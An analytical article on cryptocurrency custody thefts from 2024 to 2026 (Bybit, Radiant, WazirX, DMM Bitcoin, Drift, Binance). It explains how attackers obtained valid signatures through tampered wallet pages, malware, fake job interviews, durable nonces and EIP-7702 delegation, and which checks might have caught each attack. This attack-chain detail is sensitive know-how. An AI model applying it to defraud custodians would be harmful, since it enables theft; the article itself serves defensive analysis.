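The script could not alter what a Ledger displayed about the data it received, so the device's screen was the one place where the signers might have seen the true payload. A hardware device can present a message as labelled fields if it supports the EIP-712 standard. Otherwise it shows a hash, and the owner has to sign blind. Rivas and colleagues could not establish what Bybit's signers saw on their devices, so they reproduced the two transactions in a browser wallet and on a Trezor Model T, another maker's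 device. The fields differed between the transactions, but *data* was still a long string of hexadecimal characters.

Trail of Bits' *Implement EIP-7730 today* (2025) explains why labelled fields were not enough. EIP-712 identifies a field called "data" but does not indicate that the field contains a further instruction or how to decode it. The change of *operation* from 0 to 1 would have been visible, but only someone who knew what the digit meant would have understood it. Even an expert at Bybit might have approved it, because the company had signed a legitimate delegate call on 14 January to move some mETH.

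According to CertiK, Zhou said in a livestream two hours after the theft that he had checked the web address but not verified the transaction on his Ledger before signing. The address really was Safe's, so the check was falsely reassuring.

More signers would have helped only to the extent that they looked at something other than the page. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each signer has a 20% chance of noticing an odd payload on the device. If those chances are independent, three signers all miss it with probability

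0.8³ ≈ 0.51

and ten signers with probability 0.11. If each of them reads only the web page, the probability is 1 however many there are. The independent case is probably too generous as well. Bybit's signers used the same kind of device and had seen the same earlier transactions, so a display that one of them found unreadable was likely to defeat the others.

### Bybit and Safe on who was responsible

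The first accounts suggested that the breach was at Bybit. On the night of the theft, Safe said that its logs showed no unauthorized access to its infrastructure. *(Not So) Safe{Wallet}* (2025), by the security researcher adnanthekhan, called this response pure denial. The same day as Safe's statement, Trail of Bits' *The $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025) suggested that the attackers had compromised several signers' devices. That was a reasonable guess, since attackers had done this to the lending project Radiant Capital four months earlier.

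Bybit responded on 26 February by releasing the interim findings of Sygnia and Verichains, a second forensic firm. Both traced the attack to Safe's AWS storage, and neither found any sign of a break-in at Bybit. Safe then confirmed that the attackers had worked through a developer's machine, but it maintained that its frontend, source code and contracts were not compromised, The Block reported. The frontend claim is hard to reconcile with an altered script on Safe's own site, unless Safe meant only the code in its repository. Changpeng Zhao, the former chief executive of Binance, complained that the statement was vague. He also asked how the attackers had got past the Ledger step with several signers, a question better directed at Bybit.

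Bybit and Safe never fully agreed on what to emphasize about the theft. In June 2025, Bybit's *The Billion-Dollar Heist and What It Means for Crypto Security* (2025) still blamed a compromised external multisignature service and stressed that the hack had not breached Bybit's own infrastructure. Safe said it had limited privileged access to a few developers and required several peer reviews before any production change. Those reviews evidently did not cover an intruder who could write to the storage directly. Adnanthekhan examined Safe's public release process after the theft and concluded that any single developer could have inserted a backdoor. He found no evidence that the attackers had used that route, but his finding makes Safe's account of its controls less reassuring. Safe changed the process on 26 February.

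*Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft*, in Communications of the ACM, includes the assessment that Bybit's signers approved the transaction without verifying its full details on their devices. *Bridging the Cybersecurity Gap Between Web2 and Web3* (2026) faults the company for weak oversight of outside wallet software and too little independent verification before approval.

Both criticisms seem fair. Safe's breach caused the theft, and Bybit could not have prevented the breach. But Bybit had relied on one outside website to describe every payment from a wallet that held well over $1 billion. Bybit has repeatedly said that nobody broke into its own systems, which is true but does not answer the criticism, because the attackers did not need to. Checking a transaction on the signing device is meant to protect signers when the computer or the website shows them false details.

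### Checks that could have exposed the mismatch

The easiest check was to compare the recipient shown on the Ledger with the hot wallet's address, which Bybit had sent funds to before and could have kept on paper. The two addresses have nothing in common after the opening 0x. A *value* of zero would also have revealed the fraud. Both checks were possible only if the device displayed those fields.

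If the Ledger displayed only a hash, the signers needed a hash from a source other than Safe's page to compare it with. GridPlus, which sells a competing hardware device, points out that the altered page could have displayed whatever hash the signers expected to see. The comparison works if someone enters the agreed recipient, amount and nonce on a separate computer, calculates the hash and compares it with the one on the device. The hash of the genuine transfer would have differed from the one on the Ledger, and the signers could have stopped.

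Trail of Bits estimates that rigorously comparing a transaction across devices takes several minutes, and considers this unrealistic for ordinary users. For an exchange, that would have been little time to spend on a transfer as large as the one Bybit intended to make, which was worth between $35 million and $80 million at *RiskTagger*'s valuation, depending on which account of the amount is right.

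Some seemingly careful checks would not have detected the attack. *What Blind Signing Actually Means* (Marc, 2026) describes signers who copy a transaction's data from Safe's page into an outside decoder and treat a matching result as confirmation. At Bybit, the decoder would have received the genuine transfer, because the script swapped the transaction only at the moment of signing. A simulation that used the page's data would have failed for the same reason.

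Bybit could also have checked the signatures, each of which reached Safe's server with transaction details that it did not match. Software run by Bybit could have compared the first signature with the displayed transfer and warned the other two signers. Safe could have run the same check, as it now does. Either check would have stopped the attack in the form it took. However, Rivas and colleagues note that attackers who control a page's script can also change the text that signers see. They could have stored the true payload on the server with its matching signature and disguised it on screen.

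The same difficulty limits proposals to protect the page. BlockSec recommends integrity checks, in which the browser refuses a script whose hash differs from the one listed in the page. Rivas and colleagues think this would have worked if the attackers could alter only the scripts. If they could also edit the page, they could have changed the hashes to match. They may well have been able to edit it, since Safe seems to have served the whole site from the same storage.

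## Other thefts that deceived signers or passed through a custody vendor

Attackers used much the same method before and after the Bybit theft, obtaining valid signatures on transactions that the victims had not meant to make. They robbed the exchanges DMM Bitcoin and WazirX and the lending project Radiant Capital this way in 2024, and the trading platform Drift in April 2026.

The Bybit attackers altered the web page that described the payment. Other attackers can put malware on the signer's computer or change the request before it reaches the signer. A check that detects one of these methods can miss another.

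### Radiant Capital: malware on the signers' computers

Radiant ran lending pools on several blockchains and controlled them through a Safe wallet. Any three of eleven key holders could approve an important change, according to Halborn. In September 2024 a developer received a Telegram message from someone posing as a former contractor. The attached file looked like a PDF but installed malware, and developers shared it with one another for comments. The attackers compromised at least three developers' devices, according to Hacken's *Radiant’s Automated Incident Response Was Not Ready for Access Control Attack*.

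On 16 October the developers tried to make a routine adjustment to emissions, the rate at which Radiant pays out reward tokens, as CryptoSlate reported. Safe's page was genuine this time, and it showed the adjustment. The malware swapped the payload on its way to each developer's Ledger. The new payload called transferOwnership, a function that gave the attackers control of the lending pools. *One PDF, $50M Gone*, by OneKey, a competing maker of hardware wallets, points out that the Ledgers could not decode Safe transactions, so the developers signed without seeing what they were approving.

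The attackers needed three signatures on the same false payload, and they collected them over several attempts that seemed to fail. According to Halborn, Radiant's signers expected occasional failures, so they tried again when they saw an error message. The Safe contract's design helped the attackers because its nonce advances only when a transaction is executed. An attempt that fails before reaching the blockchain leaves the nonce unchanged, so a signature that malware captured during that attempt remains usable.

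Radiant took more care than Bybit did four months later. Its team simulated the transactions in Tenderly, which previews a transaction's effects, and verified the payload data, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Radiant Capital Shares Update After Sophisticated Cyberattack Leading to $50M in Losses*. Neither check showed an obvious discrepancy. The simulation probably used the details displayed on the infected computers, and the developers may have read the payload data there too. The attackers began deleting their malware three minutes after the theft.

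Hacken puts the loss from the attack itself at $48 million, plus $5 million to $6 million taken through standing permissions users had given Radiant's contracts to spend their tokens.

Halborn also criticizes the number of signers, because eleven key holders gave the attackers eleven people to target. If a thief has a 5% chance of compromising any given holder, the chance of compromising at least three of eleven is about 1.5%, roughly thirteen times the chance for three of five. This calculation assumes independent break-ins, so it may understate the risk at Radiant, where one file passed between colleagues seems to have infected several of them.

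### WazirX and Liminal

The Indian exchange WazirX lost about $235 million on 18 July 2024 from a Safe wallet that it operated through Liminal, a custody vendor. The wallet had six signers, five at WazirX and one at Liminal. A payment normally needed signatures from three WazirX staff, who used Ledger devices, and then one from Liminal. In theory, this was a better arrangement than Bybit's because a second company had to agree.

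WazirX said that its staff had signed something different from what Liminal's interface showed. In a statement quoted by PYMNTS, it said it suspected that someone had replaced the payload to take control of the wallet. Liminal replied that nobody had breached its platform.

Liminal concluded from mismatched hashes that the attackers controlled a WazirX employee's computer. According to its account, which BusinessWorld published, Liminal's server built an attempted transfer of GALA, a gaming token, and supplied the correct hash. The employee's computer returned a signature for a different hash. Liminal's platform detected the mismatch, rejected the transaction and displayed an error, but by then the signature existed and the attackers could copy it.

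The mismatch shows only that something changed the payload after Liminal's server built it and before the device signed. Malware on a laptop could have done this, as at Radiant. An altered script on Liminal's web page could also have done it, as at Bybit, where investigators found no break-in at the exchange. WazirX's argument has a similar gap, since malware on its laptops could have changed how an uncompromised Liminal page looked.

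Outside investigators did not resolve the dispute. WazirX announced that Mandiant had found no evidence of compromise on the three laptops used for signing, and Liminal announced that the accounting firm Grant Thornton had found none in Liminal's systems. Unless the attackers interfered somewhere between the two companies' systems, either Mandiant or Grant Thornton missed a compromise.

Wherever the intruders got in, Liminal's signature should have been the last safeguard. WazirX's preliminary findings, reported in Inc42's *[Update] WazirX’s Crypto Heist* (2024), were that the attack had bypassed Liminal's final verification and that Liminal's policy should have blocked the transaction because it did not go to an approved address. Liminal dismissed the findings and blamed "an external source". According to Unlock Blockchain, it also stressed that WazirX had created the wallet before becoming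 a customer and had only later imported it into Liminal's platform. The wallet's origin does little to explain why the transaction received Liminal's signature. Liminal's software may have compared the described payment with the list of approved addresses without examining what the payload would do to the wallet, but nobody has shown this publicly.

Liminal's rejection of the GALA transaction also suggests a limit to the check that Safe's server lacked at the time of the Bybit theft. A vendor can refuse to use a mismatched signature, but the contract will still accept it from anyone else. To cancel the signature, WazirX would have had to execute another transaction with the same nonce or remove that signer from the wallet. An ordinary error message can lead signers to try again, but a mismatch of this kind is strong evidence of tampering, and the safe response is to stop all signing until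 someone has explained it.

### DMM Bitcoin and Ginco

On 31 May 2024, attackers stole 4,502.9 bitcoin, worth about $308 million, from the Japanese exchange DMM Bitcoin through Ginco, its wallet software supplier. The FBI, the US Defense Department's Cyber Crime Center and Japan's National Police Agency blamed the North Korean group TraderTraitor in a joint statement that December, according to SecurityWeek's *FBI Blames North Korea for $308M Cryptocurrency Hack* (2024). Japan's financial regulator and its national cybersecurity centre joined the attribution, according to Trend Micro's *TraderTraitor(トレイダートレイター)とは* (2024). The FBI later held the same group responsible for the Bybit theft.

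In late March, someone posing as a recruiter contacted a Ginco employee on LinkedIn and sent a link to a Python script, presented as a pre-employment test. The employee had access to Ginco's wallet management system, according to the passage quoted in Bloomberg Law's *FBI Says North Korea Actors Stole $308 Million From Crypto’s DMM* (2024). The employee copied the code to a personal GitHub page, and the attackers gained initial access. From mid-May, they used stolen session cookies to impersonate the employee and enter Ginco's unencrypted communications system. In late May, they probably used that access to alter a genuine transaction request from a DMM employee. They changed the amount and the destination, according to Daum's *North Korean hackers behind $307 million DMM Bitcoin heist, FBI says*.

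The authorities described this last step as "likely". They did not give the wallet's quorum or explain what DMM's signers saw, so it is unclear whether anyone looked at the altered payment before it went out.

Unlike the Radiant theft, this one need not have involved blind signing, because a hardware device can show a Bitcoin payment's recipient and amount in full. But if the attackers changed the request before Ginco's software built the payload, the web page, a simulation and the device would all have correctly shown the thieves' address. A signer could then have found the fraud only by comparing the payment with the DMM employee's original request.

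DMM Bitcoin announced in December that it would close.

### Drift: approvals that did not expire

Drift, a platform on the Solana blockchain, let any two of the five members of its Security Council approve an administrative change. Approved changes took effect immediately because Drift had set no timelock (a compulsory delay between approval and execution). On 1 April 2026, an attacker took over the platform using two approvals that council members had given days earlier.

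An ordinary Solana transaction includes the hash of a recent block and expires after about 60 to 90 seconds. Someone who wants to sign now and submit later can replace that hash with a durable nonce, a value stored in a special account on the blockchain. The transaction then stays valid until someone advances the nonce. This helps people who sign offline, but it also lets a thief who has tricked one signer hold the signature while working on the next.

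BlockSec's *Drift Protocol Incident* (2026) reconstructs the attacker's preparations from public records. Four durable nonce accounts appeared on 23 March, two linked to council members and two under the attacker's control. On 27 March Drift changed the council's membership, which invalidated the signatures the attacker had collected. By 30 March the attacker apparently had enough signatures again. BlockSec suggests that the change may have helped the attacker, since signers expect administrative requests during a handover.

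On 1 April Drift made a legitimate test withdrawal from its insurance fund. About a minute later the attacker submitted two pre-signed transactions. The first proposed a transfer of administrative control and supplied one approval. The second supplied the other approval and carried out the transfer. As administrator, the attacker made Drift accept a nearly worthless token as collateral at an inflated price, relaxed the withdrawal limits and took out real assets in 31 withdrawals over about 12 minutes. BlockSec counted $285.3 million arriving in the attacker's account. Drift's recovery update listed $295.7 million in stolen tokens, and its later recovery plan gave a figure of $295.4 million.

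Drift's April account of the investigation explains how the attackers probably reached its staff. In autumn 2025, people posing as a trading firm approached Drift contributors at a conference. Over the next six months, the group met contributors in person in several countries, discussed trading strategies and deposited more than $1 million of its own money on the platform. One contributor may have been compromised by copying a code repository the group shared, and the group persuaded another to install a test version of a supposed wallet app. Drift called these findings preliminary because the devices were still being examined.

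It never became clear how this access produced the signatures. In June, Drift (2026) announced that Mandiant had attributed the attack to a North Korean group it tracks as UNC6862, but did not explain what the signers had seen or done. BlockSec thinks the attacker used phishing or misleading signing requests and did not steal the signers' keys. The head of the security firm Cyvers told DL News that signers had approved malicious transactions "without realizing it". Drift wrote of removing "compromised wallets" from the quorum, which could mean that malware had tampered with the signing.

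The signers very probably did not understand what they were approving. They used hardware wallets, but according to Cyfrin, a security firm, such devices show complex Solana instructions as raw hexadecimal data, which nobody could practically check. It is less clear whether a web page, malware or people they had come to trust misled them, because outside analysts can see on the blockchain that someone signed but not what was on the signer's screen.

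OtterSec's *Solana Multisig Security* (2025), published the day after the Bybit theft, warned that an attacker could collect signatures on durable-nonce transactions and use them at any later time. It advised teams to search the blockchain for durable nonce accounts belonging to their signers. If there were none, each signer could sign and submit in turn, then wait two minutes for any other signature obtained by trickery to expire. In the Drift case, the first suspicious nonce accounts were publicly visible for nine days before the theft, and this search would probably have found the ones linked to council members.

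### Why each target needs its own defence

The table sets the four thefts side by side.

| Case | Quorum | Route in | What the attackers falsified | Known checks | Loss | Open question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DMM Bitcoin, May 2024 | Not in the joint statement | Fake job test for a Ginco employee | Amount and destination of a genuine request | None described | $308 million | What the signers saw |
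| WazirX, July 2024 | 4 of 6, normally including Liminal | Unknown | Payload behind an apparent token transfer | Ledgers, approved addresses, Liminal's review | About $235 million | Whose systems the attackers entered |
| Radiant, October 2024 | 3 of 11 | Malicious file sent to a developer | Payload behind a routine adjustment | Ledgers, simulation, payload review | About $50 million | Where the developers read the payload |
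| Drift, April 2026 | 2 of 5 | Probably a false trading firm | Apparent purpose of the approvals | Hardware wallets | $285–296 million | How the attackers misled the signers |

Counting Bybit, thieves in five large thefts over 23 months obtained valid signatures without any known theft of a signing key. Deceiving signers is a repeated method used by more than one team. TRM Labs' *North Korea Stole 76% of All Crypto Hack Value in 2026* (2026) assesses the group behind Drift as North Korean but distinct from TraderTraitor.

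If attackers have altered only the vendor's web page, the signer's computer is still trustworthy. The signer can then use another supplier's program on that computer to make the independent hash comparison that could have exposed the fraud at Bybit.

Malware on the computer can also interfere with that program, so signers have to make the comparison on other equipment, such as a hardware device that can decode the payload or a computer reserved for signing. Drift now plans to require dedicated signing devices and to have signers verify each transaction outside the main interface. Attackers who use malware have to infect enough computers to meet the quorum, so separate machines increase the number they must compromise, provided that the signers do not exchange files or install the same software on them.

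Neither precaution helps when the request is false. Rivas and colleagues explain that a Safe wallet sends proposed transactions to the signers through a server called the Client Gateway, and other vendors have similar channels. An intruder in such a channel can submit a well-formed payment to the wrong address, and a clean computer with a secure hardware device will display that address correctly. The signer needs to confirm the recipient and amount with the person who asked for the payment, through a channel the vendor does not run. At DMM Bitcoin, a telephone call to the employee who had made the request could have exposed the change. A list of approved addresses would also help if the exchange kept it where Ginco's staff could not edit it.

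A telephone call to confirm a transaction is of little use where machines sign automatically. In September 2026 the exchange Bitget blamed a theft on suspected North Korean attackers who had compromised a backend wallet system and spoofed transaction data (The Hacker News, *Bitget Says Suspected North Korean Hackers Stole $351.6M After Backend Compromise*, 2026). *Bitget Restarts Bitcoin Withdrawals Following $387.5m Wallet Breach* (Mascellino, 2026) gave a higher loss and reported that the money came from hot wallets and "warm" ones, an intermediate tier between hot and cold. For such wallets, software has to compare each transaction with a record of the customer's original request that an intruder in the wallet system cannot change.

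## The Binance theft: valid signatures from a hijacked signing service

On 29 October 2026, attackers reached the signing service for the hot wallets of Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. They took about $6.34 billion by Binance's count. It was the largest cryptocurrency theft on record, roughly four times the loss at Bybit. The wallets used MPC custody, and Binance has found no sign that a private key leaked.

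TRM Labs' *North Korea Steals USD 6.36 Billion From Binance* (2026) gives a slightly higher figure and says the coins left Binance on ten blockchains. Estimates of the total differ partly because prices moved. TRM valued the coins when they were transferred, and they were worth $6.23 billion when it published, according to EconoTimes' *TRM Labs Links $6.3 Billion Binance Theft to North Korea-Linked Hackers* (2026). Elliptic, another firm that traces stolen coins, puts the loss at $6.43 billion, according to Radar Digital's *Binance* (2026). Binance keeps the vast majority of customers' assets in cold wallets, its co-chief executive Richard Teng said in AP's *What to know about the $6.3 bil. hack on Binance* (2026), and the attackers did not reach those wallets.

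### From a tampered installer to the signing service

Binance (2026) published its initial findings on 3 November. Radar Digital's *Binance details US$ 6.34 billion attack and fake interview* (2026) lists the steps by date.

In June an engineer on the wallet infrastructure team installed a tampered version of Homebrew, a popular tool for managing software, while trying to set up an AI coding assistant. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and renewed the engineer's credentials, but by then the attackers had learned what the engineer worked on and who the engineer's colleagues were.

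In September a supposed recruiter contacted a second engineer through a legitimate job site. The engineer had a video interview, then spoke with someone who claimed to run a company that did not exist. The engineer was then given a programming task and downloaded a code repository for it. During setup, malware in the repository replaced a genuine development component and connected to a server the attackers controlled. Binance's endpoint protection (software that watches computers for malicious activity) missed the malware, and the attackers removed traces of the infection, according to *Binance CEO says ‘months-long campaign’ led to $6.3 billion theft* (Greig, 2026).

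Binance told the public that it had stopped 57 other North Korean attempts during 2026, many of them with similar fake interviews and doctored developer tools. The number is meant to be reassuring, but it also shows how little a good success rate is worth against a persistent attacker. If a company stops each attempt with 98% probability, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 58 succeeds is

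1 − 0.98⁵⁸ ≈ 0.69

By 20 October the attackers had used an internal AI tool to move from the second engineer's computer to the systems of two other engineers who worked on the wallets. One of the two was the engineer from June, whose computer Binance had already replaced, according to Basis Desk's *Binance Details $6.34B Hot Wallet Exploit Path* (2026). On these systems the attackers found a deployment token, a credential that lets its holder start containers on the company's servers. A container is a packaged program that runs with its own settings and permissions.

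Nine days later the attackers used one of those engineers' computers and the stolen token to start a container with a malicious script inside. They could reach the signing service from that container.

Binance has since rebuilt the AI tool, which played a similar role in the attack to the developer logins at Safe and LayerZero. If a tool can read files or run commands for several engineers, an intruder who controls it, or can use it as one of them, may gain the access that all of them have.

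### Why the key shares signed

In an MPC hot wallet, servers hold the key shares and sign any request they accept as genuine. The attackers sent their requests through the exchange's own signing service, so the servers ran the protocol correctly and returned valid signatures, as they would have for a customer. The attackers didn't have to steal a share, and they never attacked the mathematics that keeps the shares secret.

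A server could refuse a bad request if it received the full payload and compared it with an independent record of what customers had asked for. But a threshold protocol for ECDSA needs only a hash, which does not reveal the recipient or the amount. If the servers receive only the hash, or a description supplied by the same signing service, they are signing blind, as Bybit's executives were. It is not publicly known how much Binance's servers checked. The company has introduced "enhanced wallet-service risk controls" since the theft, so the earlier controls presumably allowed requests that they should have stopped.

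Once the attackers controlled the container, they could obtain signatures from many wallets through that one service, so the real threshold was one, however many servers had to sign. They had compromised at least three engineers' computers along the way, but these do not raise the threshold to three, because each computer only helped them reach the next and none of the engineers had to approve a payment.

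### EIP-7702 and lasting control

The attackers moved some of the money out of Binance as ordinary payments, each signed separately. For Binance's largest Ethereum hot wallet, which blockchain explorers label Binance 14, they used EIP-7702, a feature Ethereum introduced in May 2025.

Before then, an ordinary Ethereum account could do only what its key signed. Under EIP-7702, the key can also sign an authorization that names a contract. Once the network accepts the authorization, it attaches a pointer to the account, and anyone who calls the account runs the named contract's code, which can spend the account's coins. The feature exists for conveniences such as bundling ten payments into one transaction, which an owner can do with a suitable contract.

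Four properties of the authorization mattered at Binance:

- It contains no recipient and no amount, only a contract address, a number identifying the blockchain, and a nonce. A policy engine that checks payments against spending limits and approved recipients finds neither in it, and has to recognize this type of payload in order to reject it.
- Anyone can submit it. The signed authorization travels inside another person's transaction, and that person pays the fee.
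- The named contract decides who may give orders. If its author wrote it to obey only one outside address, that address controls the account's funds.
- It stays in force until the same key signs another authorization that replaces or cancels it.

The effect is similar to that of the delegate call at Bybit, where one valid approval also let outside code run on the victim's wallet. But EIP-7702 does not apply to a Safe wallet, which is a contract without a private key. An MPC wallet on Ethereum is usually an ordinary account whose key is split, so it gained the ability to run contract code, and the associated risk, when the network adopted EIP-7702 in May 2025. A custodian whose signing software was safe in April could therefore have become exposed in May without changing that software.

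### Fifty authorizations, one match

*How the Biggest Theft in History Happened* (Donnelly, 2026), based on blockchain records examined the day after the theft, is the most detailed public reconstruction. The attacker spent about 37 hours preparing on public blockchains. They wrote a contract that let a single address send everything wherever it chose, then rehearsed the takeover on three wallets of their own, moving a few dollars each time. The last rehearsal, about four hours before the theft, used the same code that later emptied Binance 14. The rehearsals involved only the attacker's own wallets, so an observer would have had little reason to warn Binance, whereas at Drift suspicious accounts had been linked to council members for days.

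The attacker's main difficulty was predicting Binance 14's nonce. Every Ethereum account has a nonce that goes up by one with each transaction it sends, and an authorization takes effect only if it carries the account's current nonce when it arrives. Binance 14 had sent 18.9 million transactions and was constantly paying customers, so the attacker could not know what its nonce would be at that moment.

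The attacker therefore had the wallet sign fifty authorizations, with consecutive nonces from 18,914,775 to 18,914,824, and submitted all of them in one transaction at 20:20 UTC. According to Donnelly, nonce 18,914,809, the 35th in the series, matched the wallet's counter, and the network ignored the other 49. If the wallet had sent another 16 transactions first, its counter would have passed the end of the range and all fifty would have failed, but the attacker could then have asked for fifty more.

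The transaction came from the attacker's address, which had received its funds through Tornado Cash, a service that mixes coins to hide their origin. *EIP-7702 and the Binance drain* (Chowdhary, 2026) also reported this. Software that watched only for payments out of Binance 14 would have detected nothing unusual, because no coins had moved.

Press accounts of the company's report describe this step differently. Greig writes that 50 other transactions enabled the theft, and Basis Desk refers to 50 signing transactions. The most likely explanation is that Binance counted requests to its signing service, each of which produced one authorization, while the blockchain shows the single transaction that delivered those authorizations.

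At 20:24:23 the attacker called the contract. One transaction moved about 167,000 ether and 63 kinds of token, including 1.6 billion USDT, a coin pegged to the US dollar. The stolen assets were worth about $2.53 billion in total, and exactly one ether remained.

The delegation helped the attacker because none of the fifty signature requests moved money, and after the match the attacker needed no further signatures from Binance. Donnelly argues that it spared the attacker from requesting 64 separate payments, any of which someone might have noticed. That can't be the whole advantage, because the attacker still requested fifty signatures.

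Binance 14 controlled a second account that held USDC, and transfers from that account required only an order from Binance 14. The attacker soon gave that order, taking 780 million USDC and then another 43 million. Together with the first sweep, these thefts come to about $3.35 billion, or 53% of the total loss.

Most of the other $3 billion seems to have left as ordinary payments. A custodian that blocked every EIP-7702 authorization but left its signing service open to a hostile container would therefore still have lost about twice as much as Bybit did. The hijacked signing service made the theft possible, and EIP-7702 made the loss larger and harder to stop.

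### Why transfers continued after Binance suspended withdrawals

Binance quickly noticed the first large transfers, while the theft was still under way. The timeline below combines Donnelly's reconstruction with the times in Binance's report, as Radar Digital relayed them.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 29 October, 20:05–20:09 | 233.46 million XRP leave five hot wallets |
| From 20:05 | Payments follow on Base, Optimism, Bitcoin and Tron, including 18,270 bitcoin and 612.7 million USDT |
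| 20:20 | The attacker submits fifty authorizations for Binance 14 |
| 20:24:23 | One transaction takes about $2.53 billion from Binance 14 |
| 20:24:47 | A second Ethereum wallet, Binance 16, pays the attacker 28,000 ether |
| Within the next ten minutes | Wallets on Arbitrum and Avalanche pay the attacker |
| 21:29 | Binance posts that user funds are safe |
| 23:56 | The last unauthorized transfer, of 2,961.9 ether, goes through |
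| 30 October, 00:10 | Binance finishes cancelling the delegation |

Greig reported that almost $400 million was gone when the alarm reached Binance's staff, and that $1.4 billion in bitcoin was stolen while they were investigating. Most of the theft took about 20 minutes, which is too fast for an investigation that starts with people working out whether a transfer is genuine.

Binance also suspended withdrawals, which stopped customers' requests from reaching the signers. But the attacker's contract could bypass that route and move the delegated wallet's coins directly, with a transaction that the attacker signed and paid for. Meanwhile, according to Donnelly, Binance's own operations kept sending money into Binance 14, where the thief could take it. The reassurance that the exchange posted at 21:29 was true only in the sense that Binance intended to cover the loss. By then the delegation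 had been active for more than an hour, and it would stay active for well over two hours more.

To end the delegation, Binance had to use the wallet's key to sign a new authorization that cancelled the old one. A company that kept the key on one secure device could have done this with standard software as soon as it understood the problem. Binance had no single private key that could cancel the delegation at once, so its engineers had to devise a procedure for the distributed system during the attack. Greig reports that the company said it lost valuable time doing this.

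Distributed signing explains only part of the delay. The same system had signed fifty authorizations for the attackers shortly before 20:20, so it could produce this kind of signature quickly. A more likely obstacle is that Binance's staff had no rehearsed way to request one, and the intruders had entered the service that staff would normally have used. Shutting that service down would have stopped new malicious requests, but it would also have removed the usual way to cancel the delegation. Binance could not simply have kept a signed cancellation in reserve, because each authorization is valid for one nonce and the wallet used up nonces all day.

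Replacing the key shares would not have helped either. MPC systems can refresh their shares, which makes any stolen old ones useless, but the new shares belong to the same key and address. The delegation is attached to that address, so it would have remained in place, and refreshing shares does not invalidate a signature the attacker already has.

### Bitget and the question of whether it failed the same way

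Bitget lost about $387 million five weeks before the Binance theft. Donnelly writes that it happened "the same way" but gives no details to support this. Bitget itself blamed a compromised backend wallet system and spoofed transaction data.

That does sound like the same kind of attack. In both cases the intruders entered systems upstream of the keys, and the exchange's own software then released the money.

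But "spoofed transaction data" could describe two failures. The attackers may have sent the signers withdrawal requests that no customer had made, which would closely match the ordinary payments at Binance. Or they may have falsified the records that the signers or a policy engine consulted, so that a real check produced the wrong result, as happened to LayerZero's verifier in the KelpDAO theft. An exchange would respond to the first by restricting which programs can request signatures, and to the second by drawing its records from a source the wallet system cannot alter. Bitget's explanation does not make clear which failure occurred, and it gives no indication that EIP-7702 was involved. Bitget also lost money from "warm" wallets, whereas Binance described only its hot wallets as affected.

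Bitget is therefore reasonable evidence that the takeover at Binance was not a freak event, but weak evidence about how such takeovers usually work.

### The FBI's attribution and North Korea's denial

On the day of the attack, TRM Labs blamed TraderTraitor, the North Korean group that the FBI held responsible for the Bybit theft. In AP's *Blockchain intelligence firms link North Korea to $6.3B hack on Binance* (2026), the firm expressed "high confidence" and said several features matched earlier North Korean thefts. The chief executive of Chainalysis, a competitor, thought the same group was probably responsible. The FBI and other US agencies made the same attribution over the weekend.

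On 2 November Kim Yo Jong, speaking for North Korea, denied any part in the theft. According to Greig, she called the accusation an "absurd" attempt to damage the country's image and said its government opposed malicious acts in cyberspace. No court has ruled on the matter.

The attribution is probably right, given that the FBI and two competing tracing firms agree and that the fake job interview resembles the group's approach in the DMM Bitcoin theft. But the firms reached their view very early, before Binance had worked out how the attackers got in, and a capable imitator could copy the methods of past thefts.

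### The early report of a leaked key

Blockaid, a security firm, detected the outflow in under two minutes. Eleven minutes later, its automated analysis gave a different explanation for the theft, concluding that someone had leaked the private key. Its first post-mortem, which FintecDaily's *深度复盘币安 55 亿美元被盗案* (2026) published in Chinese translation, said the attacker signed the EIP-7702 authorization with a copy of the key. It estimated the loss at $5.5 billion or more.

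This mistake was understandable, because a signature looks identical on the blockchain whether a thief used a stolen copy of the key or got the owner's system to sign. Before MPC custody became common, thieves who produced a valid signature had usually stolen the key.

Binance contradicted the report within hours. Its *Security Incident Update* of 30 October said the attacker had probably submitted unauthorized withdrawals after getting into a service container through the laptop of a DevOps engineer (someone who runs the systems on which a company deploys its software). The update also said Binance had "found no evidence of any wallet private key leak". AP reported that by the next day Binance's investigators had found further points of entry, and the account of 3 November described the longer route through three engineers instead of a single laptop.

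The public records fit Binance's version better than Blockaid's. The attacker took funds from many wallets across ten blockchains in about 20 minutes. These wallets would normally have different keys, so a thief using leaked keys would have needed many of them, while one signing service could serve every wallet. Binance 16's payment to the attacker also went out between small customer withdrawals, as would be expected if it had passed through the same queue. Neither observation is conclusive, since an intruder who copied a large store of keys or shares could have produced similar records.

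Binance, the company that lost the money, reported no evidence of a leak, which does not rule one out. Donnelly went further, writing on 30 October that nobody had stolen the keys. If the attackers copied any key shares, rebuilding the container and replacing credentials would not be enough, and Binance would have to refresh the shares or move its funds to new addresses.

Binance calls its findings preliminary and has hired an outside security company to check them. That check may also be useful for simpler claims, such as how much of the affected assets Binance had replaced. Basis Desk noted that Binance's report gave 98% by 31 October, whereas separate updates gave 90% for that date and about 95% two days later. The figures may measure different things.

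The reviewers would do their most useful work on the last few steps of the route, between the deployment token and the first signature. The signing service may have trusted any container that Binance's deployment system had started, or the attackers may have stolen another credential that identified them as a legitimate wallet program. In the first case, every engineer who could deploy software could also, in effect, spend from the hot wallets. The reviewers would also need to search the servers that hold the key shares for signs that the shares were copied, because the evidence that the attackers hijacked the service rather than stole a key still comes largely from Binance's own examination of those machines.

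## How threshold-signature libraries have leaked whole keys

The Binance attackers got honest servers to sign, so they didn't need to break the cryptography that keeps key shares secret. But that cryptography and the software implementing it have also had serious flaws. From 2021 to 2025, researchers repeatedly showed that one dishonest signer could recover a whole key from widely used MPC software, sometimes after a single signature, and then sign alone regardless of the wallet's stated quorum.

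### Why ECDSA is hard to split

An ECDSA signature consists of two numbers, r and s. In the form that suits threshold protocols best, the equation for s is

s = k × (m + r × x) mod q

Here x is the private key, m is the hash of the payment, and k is a secret random number that the signer picks anew for each signature. Cryptographers call k a nonce, but it is unrelated to the transaction counters of the same name. The number r is public and depends only on k. "Mod q" means the remainder after division by q, a fixed 256-bit number.

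The signer has to protect k as carefully as the key. Everyone can see r, s and m once the payment is public, so anyone who learns k can rearrange the equation and calculate the key:

x = (s/k − m)/r mod q

Suppose two signers hold shares that add up to the secrets, so that x = x₁ + x₂ and k = k₁ + k₂. They can easily handle k × m, because each multiplies a share of k by the public number m and they add the results. The product of the two secrets is harder:

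k × x = k₁x₁ + k₁x₂ + k₂x₁ + k₂x₂

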